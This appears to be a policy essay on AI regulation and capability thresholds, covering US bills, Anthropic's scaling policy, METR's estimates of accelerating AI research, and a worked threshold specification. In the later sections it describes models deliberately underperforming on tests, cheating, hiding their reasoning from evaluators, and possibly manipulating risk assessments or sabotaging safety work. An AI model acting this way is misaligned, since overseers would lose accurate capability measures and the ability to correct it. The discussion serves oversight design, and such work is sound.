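Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Without binding federal standards,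 the revised act leaves open what a model has to do to count as dangerous. Two verification organizations could therefore reach opposite conclusions from similar results without either breaking a rule.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differs from licensing mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under licensing, an official who isn't convinced can withhold approval. If the government instead has to issue an order to block a model, the developer can go ahead until an official is confident enough to act. Licensing is therefore closer to the rule that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but it also gives officials more room to delay a harmless model or favor one company over another. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising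 suggestions, though his bill relies on verification organizations for the testing.

Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor for months before asking to sell it. The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, covers this case by requiring tests before internal use. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require people to keep a specified degree of oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on growth would require measuring it, which METR could do only roughly at Anthropic.

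Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the draft AI safety legislation, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

The standard of proof matters a great deal, whoever the judge is. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*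 (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A demanding standard protects developers from arbitrary decisions of the kind ARI described. But a warning sign is supposed to appear before the danger is imminent, so an official bound by this standard might have to ignore one.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. For much of that time, the Commerce Secretary could probably halt a model before the government had written the standards for judging it.

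## Should thresholds be fixed in advance at all?

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would depend for a time on one official's judgment. Some people think officials and companies should always judge each model as it appears. Others want written thresholds now. Some critics of both approaches think waiting for any sign is a mistake.

### The case for fixing thresholds now

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines," with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also recommended if-then commitments, according to the LessWrong post *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*.

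The main argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that people judge a danger more fairly before they know what they would lose by acting on it. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent a great deal on it, and competitors may be about to release their own. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* calls thresholds one of the only mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release.

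Karnofsky provides some of the best evidence for this argument, but he rejects its conclusion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's new policy, he wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, because the old policy would then have required it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

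Karnofsky blames the old thresholds for that pressure, and thinks staff can assess risk more honestly when a finding has no drastic consequences. But without a threshold, the same people still have to decide whether to slow down, and the consequences of slowing down are just as drastic, so the pressure moves from the finding to the decision. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They doubt that a report that described the risk as unacceptable but justified deployment would cause the same reaction. They still came to favor the change on balance, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

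Karnofsky also describes a threshold that worked. To stop people from getting weapons advice from Claude, staff across Anthropic, many of whom had other priorities, had to build filters into its products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on exemptions, and get outside partners to run the same filters. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something like its policy, because everyone knew that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. The next level, which he understood to require security against governments, did not have this effect. He saw no plausible way to reach it in time without pausing, possibly for years, so staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements.

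He concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is good advice for motivating a company, but a threshold is also supposed to stop one that can't make its model safe, and an achievable target can't do that.

Some readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong were angrier about the broken expectation than about the new policy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. The same reader objected that people who can change a commitment at any time haven't committed to anything.

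### The case for judgment

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues against automatic triggers. The study, published by RAND in April, reviews methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) It found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk from the same data.

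Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking five things: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and capabilities that matter for national security. But they warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires." Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Models have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

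Thresholds are hard to specify. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company had left its later safety levels undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

The record of milestones is much weaker evidence against thresholds. No government had promised to do anything when a model passed a professional exam, so doing nothing broke no commitment. The record mostly shows what happens when people leave the response to be decided later. The few thresholds that had a response attached had mixed results. Anthropic added safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached its biology threshold, but it dropped its promise to pause at the AI research threshold before reaching it. This supports the narrower claim that writing down a threshold does not guarantee an expensive response.

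In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The same month, technology companies signed a "morally binding" promise to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) on November 24, five weeks before the red lines campaign's deadline for an agreement.

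In their summary, Sarma and colleagues still recommend "clear reassessment triggers," such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026, according to METR's and Anthropic's latest figures. They also say that security policy should respond when a dangerous capability exists, before anyone sells it.

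The dispute is largely about whether crossing a threshold should automatically trigger a safeguard or only require someone to reconsider. A duty to reconsider suits uncertain cases, but a company or government can fulfill it without changing anything.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to using AGI as a threshold. They point out that building a nuclear weapon was a useful milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects came quickly. They expect AGI to have neither property. Its economic effects would depend on adoption, which could take decades. Its dangers would depend on how much power people gave it, such as whether it could order materials or direct experiments without oversight. A declaration of AGI would therefore give policymakers no guidance.

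This is a strong argument against AGI as a trigger, and the short life of OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI clause is consistent with it. It applies less well to a narrow capability with a known route to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI improving itself could speed up without limit, but they still want early warning systems for it in case they are wrong.

### The case against waiting for a sign

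The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that the response is already due. A LessWrong reader of Karnofsky's essay made a related argument about strategy. The reader recalled that about three years earlier, some people had wanted to ask governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing used in training runs. Most of the AI safety field instead worked on tests and on commitments tied to the results. The reader estimated that around 60 percent of talent and funding moved to such plans, and thought these plans had led to little regulation.

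Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less appetite for slowing AI down immediately. Both sides can cite the same lack of political will, which does not show whether a campaign for an immediate slowdown or one for if-then commitments would have done better with more support. Demanding a pause now also gives up the main advantage of an if-then commitment, which is that people can accept it without agreeing that the danger is already here.

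In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) worry instead that a government could receive a clear warning and be unable to respond. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to find out which abilities would help in many different crises.

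Their method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three features with two options each, such as whether someone intends the outcome, and look for scenarios that cover all eight combinations. They then list 65 abilities a government might need, such as containing a model that is already in use. Raters judge whether each ability would apply in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. With 28 scenarios, there are 1,820 pairs of ability and scenario.

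In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and it calls the numbers illustrative. It judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13, and that 12 of them were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of having each of those 12 ready, it would have about a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of having them all ready. Coordination within government and with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. Governments could therefore begin by deciding which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, even if they disagreed about which crisis was most likely.

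Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify triggers. A government using it would learn which abilities it needs, but not when to invest in those it might need only later. Preparation therefore complements thresholds rather than replacing them. A government can choose a lead agency at little cost before any warning, but it can't keep AI development paused indefinitely in case a danger appears.

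### What researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

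In 22 of the interviews, the researchers discussed milestones they expected or evidence that would considerably change their view. Coding ability came up eight times. "Existence proofs," meaning demonstrations that AI can do a piece of research on its own even if it often fails, came up five times. Growth in productivity and the speed-up that AI gives researchers came up three times each. The table compares some of their specific suggestions with how things stood in early December 2026.

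| Milestone suggested in 2025 | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Yes, by the time of the interviews |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Yes, in the proof language Lean: the Riemann proof has 17 million checked lines |
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Not by public models, which reach up to 27 hours |
| AI that makes researchers ten times as productive | Disputed: Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, but such reports are unreliable |
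| AI that finds a much more efficient way to pretrain models | Unclear: OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February, but that doesn't show who found the methods |
| Companies keeping very advanced systems for internal use | Partly: Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models, but to improve its filters |
| Results that people could not understand even with the AI's best explanation | Unclear: mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for only two weeks |

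The researcher who suggested the 40-hour horizon assumed reaching it would take perhaps five more doublings at four months each, and so would happen in spring 2027. On METR's latest trend, public models would reach that horizon around January.

Reaching these milestones may not have changed anyone's mind, because many of the people who named them already expected rapid progress. A more doubtful researcher at a large technology company gave a more useful answer. This researcher would "maybe" agree that runaway progress was getting closer if models became better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. This improvement is also one of the hardest milestones to measure.

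The researchers who took part are anonymous, so outsiders can't hold any of them to an answer. But Field and colleagues asked them about milestones in advance, which Santoro and Monin's experiments on the AI effect had not done, and someone could interview the same participants again.

The participants were split on red lines. One, who had left a leading company, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." Another thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people are worried about. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The sample was not random, and some participants work for companies that a red line would restrict, so the split is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. People would also still have to decide whether and how to respond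 to the reports, as they did after METR's study of Anthropic gave the public much more information about the pace of research.

### Unforeseen dangers, false alarms and implied permission

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and official rules can exclude others on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Adding a broad measure, such as the overall pace of progress, and a fixed date for reviewing the list can partly meet this objection. But a broad measure can't show which safeguard an unknown danger requires, so someone would still need the authority to act on judgment.

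False alarms are a problem because people may ignore the next warning. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince most people that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there, and thinks that one company's pause would mostly look like a false alarm.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Suppose developers release 20 harmless models a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing a threshold by mistake. That would cause one false alarm a year on average. Few customers would notice if each one led to another filter on questions about weapons, but if each one stopped the whole industry for six months, governments would probably soon abandon the threshold. Developers can therefore use less disruptive safeguards when they can't rule a danger out, and save more disruptive ones for stronger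 evidence. This works less well for automated AI research, where the less disruptive safeguards may not be enough.

A threshold can also seem to permit everything below it. Tech Policy Press cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding security flaws. A model that falls below a threshold when tested alone might therefore exceed it as part of a team. Developers can fix this by testing models in the most capable setup an attacker could use. They can also accept duties that apply below the threshold, as Anthropic does by covering all its publicly released models in its risk reports.

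Companies might still time their releases to stay just under a fixed limit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a moving limit, modeled on international bank rules. Requirements would tighten when capabilities were rising quickly across the leading developers and relax when progress slowed. Regulators would write the formula in advance, so the limit could adapt without a company under pressure making the decision. But they would need a reliable measure of progress across the whole industry, and METR could make only a rough estimate for one company, Anthropic.

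## How can a warning sign be written so that it leads to action?

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 around that figure. Thresholds for AI will usually have to rely on estimates this rough. People can still decide in advance how much doubt is enough to act on, how early to act, and what would count as a good reason not to act.

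### How likely the danger has to be

The earlier rule for safeguards applies to any response. A developer should act when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of the response divided by the loss it would avoid. If responding costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, the developer should act above 2 percent. If the response would prevent only half of that loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent. A more expensive response needs stronger evidence, so if it costs 10 and prevents the full loss, the developer should wait until the probability passes 20 percent. Each response to a danger can therefore have its own cut score.

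The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that would bear only a tenth of the harm might enter a loss of 5 instead of 50, and would wait until the probability reached 20 percent before taking even the cheap step. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Other industries have used such limits for decades. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have two limits like these. If a risk falls between the two, the company must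 keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Because nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model precisely, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a capability could lead to harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the risk would pass that limit. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm without asking how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict.

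Fixing the acceptable risk in advance guards against later excuses, but it also gives a company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and the formula is best used the same way. It won't produce the right cut score by itself, but using it requires people to state their estimates of the costs and losses.

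### From a probability to a cut score

Suppose the danger begins when AI doubles the pace of progress. If we treat METR's range as a rough statement of probability, there was about a 40 percent chance in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The estimate at which a developer should act is

cut score = dangerous level ÷ e^(*z* × *s*)

where *s* is the measurement error on a logarithmic scale, about 0.2 for METR's estimate, and *z* depends on the probability that justifies acting. It is 2.05 for 2 percent, 0.84 for 20 percent and 0 for 50 percent.

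| Probability of a doubling that justifies acting | Cut score with METR's error | Cut score with half that error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A company that waits until its best estimate reaches 2 won't act until the odds are even that the true value is at least 2. With better measurement, the lower cut scores can be raised, so a developer that finds them burdensome has a good reason to pay for better measurement.

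### How early to act

Some responses take months to prepare, so the trigger must be set well below the dangerous level. The time horizon of leading models has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, while a six-month response was being prepared, so the trigger would have to be set at about a third of the dangerous level.

| Time until the response is ready | Growth in the meantime | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
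|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56% |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31% |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 15% |
| 24 months | 102 times | 1% |

Delays in testing add to the response time. If a company tests every three months and takes a month to interpret the results, a six-month response may not be ready until ten months after the ability passes the trigger. Growth can also speed up. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a six-month response would need a trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level.

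Most safety practices for automated AI research need more than two years of preparation, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). At the recent rate of growth, the trigger for a two-year response would have to be set at 1 percent of the dangerous level, where no test could provide much evidence about the danger, so developers have to begin preparing these practices without waiting for a warning sign.

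Companies have found safety margins hard to establish. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer as models scaled up. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its methods. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### Any sign or most of them

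A developer that tracks several indicators must decide how many have to cross their cut scores before it acts. Suppose it tracks five independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless models. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the developer tests four times a year and the errors are independent each time, the chance over a year is 64 percent.

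Requiring most indicators to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the developer misses more dangers. The table assumes that each indicator misses 30 percent of dangerous models. The last column also assumes that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 50.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed dangers | Average cost of mistakes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
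| Any one of five | 23% | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Any three of five (most) | 0.1% | 16% | 0.41 |

On these assumptions, acting once any two indicators appear is the best choice, and waiting for most of them is the worst. If one model in five were dangerous, it would be best to act on any single indicator. Real indicators share some errors, so adding more helps less than it does in this calculation.

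### Capabilities that the tests miss

The calculations so far assume that a model performs as well as it can during testing, but testers sometimes fail to get its best performance. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

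METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, sets a stricter standard. A company can count a task as beyond a model only if the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious person with full access might make. That effort could include training the model on the task, giving it the most useful tools and having several copies work together.

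A model might also underperform on purpose. In the earlier example of a new virology quiz, failing the quiz reduced the probability that a model had the dangerous ability from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. But if a capable model had a 20 percent chance of failing deliberately, the probability after a failure would be about 3 percent, above the 2 percent at which a low-burden response becomes worthwhile. To bring it below 2 percent, testers would need to show that the chance of deliberate failure is under about 12 percent.

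In 2025 METR tried to show something like this for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

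The problem grew in 2026, when developers and outside evaluators found that leading models often suspected they were being tested and could solve more hard problems than before without writing down their reasoning. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily underperform, but it has an opportunity to hide something. Evaluators also learn less from a model's written reasoning if the model does much of its thinking without writing it down.

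Testers can briefly retrain a model on correct solutions and check whether its score rises more than that training should produce. They can also compare its test scores with its performance in the company's everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But AI may produce some of this evidence. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic warns that once AI research is automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate it. A low score should therefore clear a model only if testers have separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

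### A complete specification

The following specification illustrates how the parts fit together. No company or government has adopted it, and its numbers are placeholders.

Clymer and colleagues offer an intuitive definition of one danger from AI that speeds up AI research, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They say AI has automated most of a developer's research when giving up its AI agents would reduce the developer's productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and engineers. A trigger for action needs something that people can measure, and no company will run that experiment. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action."

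| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Construct | AI is speeding up AI research so much that the developer's models improve at least twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. |
| Path to harm | Dangerous capabilities arrive before the developer or the government is ready. Thieves could use stolen models to build stronger ones. AI systems that do most of the research could sabotage safety work without anyone noticing. |
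| Main measure | Growth in a capabilities index over the past 12 months, including unreleased models, divided by its yearly growth in the earlier period. |
| Supporting measures | (a) A time horizon of 50 hours on research tasks. (b) AI leads 10 percent of research work. (c) Staff report a median speed-up of 2.5 times in an anonymous survey. (d) Researchers work 2.5 times as fast with AI in a randomized trial. |
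| Cut scores | Preparation is due when the main measure reaches 1.3 or two supporting measures cross. Restriction is due when the main measure reaches 1.7. |
| Missing evidence | If the developer withholds data, or testers cannot show that a model was trying, the measure counts as crossed. |
| Judge | An evaluator with employee-like access, whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly, gathers the evidence. A public official rules within 14 days and publishes the reasons. |
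| Dates | The developer publishes the text on January 4, 2027, and it takes effect on February 1. The evaluator measures every three months. |
| Preparation | The developer informs the government within 72 hours, begins work on security against the best-resourced attackers, and within six months has tools that detect AI agents misusing its computers. |
| Restriction | The developer waits 90 days before using any model that scores five points higher on the index to help build a successor. The official extends the wait if the tools for detecting misuse don't work. |
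| Saturation | If no available test is hard enough to show that a model falls short of a cut score, preparation is due until the evaluator approves a harder test. |
| Amendment | The developer publishes changes, with reasons, 90 days before they take effect. The official must approve any change that weakens the text, and no such change applies to existing models or data. Stricter changes can take effect at once. |

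The cut scores of 1.3 and 1.7 come from the earlier table, which assumes that preparation costs 1, restriction costs 10, and either would avoid a loss of 50. The cost of restriction is the most doubtful, because competitors might gain a lot from a 90-day wait, and a long extension would cost much more.

Anthropic gave some support to a separate preparation stage when it wrote, in the same policy, that it might make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. If the dangerous level is a month of a person's work, or about 160 hours, and preparation takes six months, the lead-time calculation gives the cut score of 50 hours.

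The figure of 2.5 in the last two supporting measures comes from Cotra's square-root rule, by which a company finds better methods √*u* times as fast if AI makes its researchers *u* times as fast. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate and normally accounts for half of progress, then

overall pace = (1 + √*u*) ÷ 2

With *u* at 2.5, the overall pace is about 1.3.

The specification leaves out lines of code, which would be a simpler supporting measure, partly because a developer could change the count just by letting its models write longer programs. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code was as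 good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or conclusion.

Surveys have the weaknesses already described, but METR (2026) considers them a useful complement to other evidence. In its survey of AI users, METR asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. The specification never relies on a survey alone, and an evaluator would keep the questions the same in every round.

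Measurements are more frequent than in METR's template, which requires new tests at least every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. If effective computing power grows ninefold per year, the example in Anthropic's policy, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. If it grows ninefold every six months, a fourfold increase takes less than four.

The developer also has to agree in advance on which explanations could lower the main measure. It has 30 days to supply the evidence, and the response goes ahead in the meantime.

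| Explanation | Evidence the developer must supply | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or staff grew faster than before | Complete records of training runs and hiring | Removes the share of the acceleration that these explain |
| Earlier models scored too low because testers did not bring out their best | New tests of those models, with as much effort as for current ones | Recalculates the earlier pace |
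| Developers tuned recent models to the benchmarks | Much smaller gains on private tasks that no developer has seen | Uses the private tasks instead |

As with the hacking test, the objection that a model only recombines known methods would change nothing.

The amendment rules are stricter than usual. Pistillo reports the criticism that early frameworks lacked clear mechanisms for regular updates. In METR's template, a committee approves a change at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company publishes it on adoption. This creates a record but gives outsiders no time to object before the change takes effect. Under the 90-day rule, Anthropic's revision of July 8 could not have taken effect before October, and it would never have applied to the models that the company's August report covered.

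### Would it have fired in 2026?

The table applies the specification to the figures that Anthropic and METR had at three points in 2026.

| | February | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pace | None published, but the staff survey implies about 1.2 | Just below 2 | 1.9 |
| Preparation | Due, because tests had saturated | Due | Due |
| Restriction | Not due on the survey figure | Due | Due, unless a rival explanation holds |
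| A simpler rule: act when the best estimate reaches 2 | Not due | Not due | Not due |
| What Anthropic concluded | Threshold not crossed | Threshold not yet met | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

In February, only the saturation clause would have triggered preparation. Anthropic's staff reported a median doubling of their productivity, below the cut score of 2.5, and AI led under 1 percent of the company's research and development. But Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests, including one that would take an expert about 40 hours, so the tests could not have shown that the model fell short of 50 hours. Six months of preparation starting with Anthropic's announcement on February 10 would have ended on August 10, four days before the risk report.

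By August, Anthropic's private estimate, as Brinsa reports it, was far enough above 1.7 that restriction would have been due even if it was somewhat too high. Restriction would therefore have begun about three months before Anthropic announced it had met its threshold. This assumes that the capabilities index would have given a similar figure, which seems likely because METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

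November is less clear, although METR knew more by then. If new tests showed that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and brought the estimate down to 1.4, Lorica's figure for all developers' models, preparation would still be due but restriction would not. Removing the roughly 20 percent of the acceleration that METR did not attribute to AI would leave a pace of about 1.72, barely above the cut score. Some ways of analyzing the data gave a figure as low as 1.1, and no action would be due on the main measure at that level, so the evaluator has to choose the method of analysis before seeing the data.

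This exercise has the same weakness as the hindsight commitments in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, because its numbers date from December 2026, when all the results were known. It shows that such a rule can give definite answers with the evidence companies actually have, but not that anyone would have chosen these numbers in January. The main difference from the simpler rule is that this one allows action under doubt. People who consider restriction much worse, say 25 on the same scale, would wait for even odds and would not have restricted anything in 2026.

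### How a developer could still avoid it

The easiest way for a developer to avoid triggering the warning sign would be to keep its strongest models out of the data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The specification includes unreleased models, but a developer could postpone scoring one until just after a measurement date, or call it an experiment rather than a model. An evaluator with employee-like access would have a good chance of noticing this, as long as staff were free to talk.

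A developer could also exploit the accepted explanations. If it put much more effort into retesting its old models than into testing new ones, the earlier pace would look faster and the acceleration smaller. Requiring equal effort helps, but effort is hard to compare between a model that answers questions and one that works for days. The evaluator could do the retesting itself, but it would need the developer's computers and, for some models, help from the developer's engineers.

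Confidentiality creates another loophole, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR study showed. Under the specification, the official sees everything and publishes the reasons for the ruling. But if the official can't explain those reasons without revealing methods that would help competitors, the public has to trust the official instead of the company.

A developer could also comply in name only, by announcing a security project and giving it three people, or by buying monitoring software that nobody checks. The preparation stage therefore includes a test of whether the monitoring tools catch an AI agent that misuses computing power. An evaluator could stage such misuse without telling the team that runs the tools. No comparable test exists for the first months of a security project that takes years.

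Employees may notice evasion before evaluators do. METR's template gives employees a clear procedure for reporting practices that seem to break the policy, anonymously if they prefer. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations.

None of this would stop a company from withdrawing a voluntary specification. The 90-day notice would make a withdrawal public and slow, and investors and customers might object, but a company that expected to lose more from the restrictions than from those objections could still withdraw it. A law could remove that option for the developers it covers, but they could still move their research to a country without the same rule.
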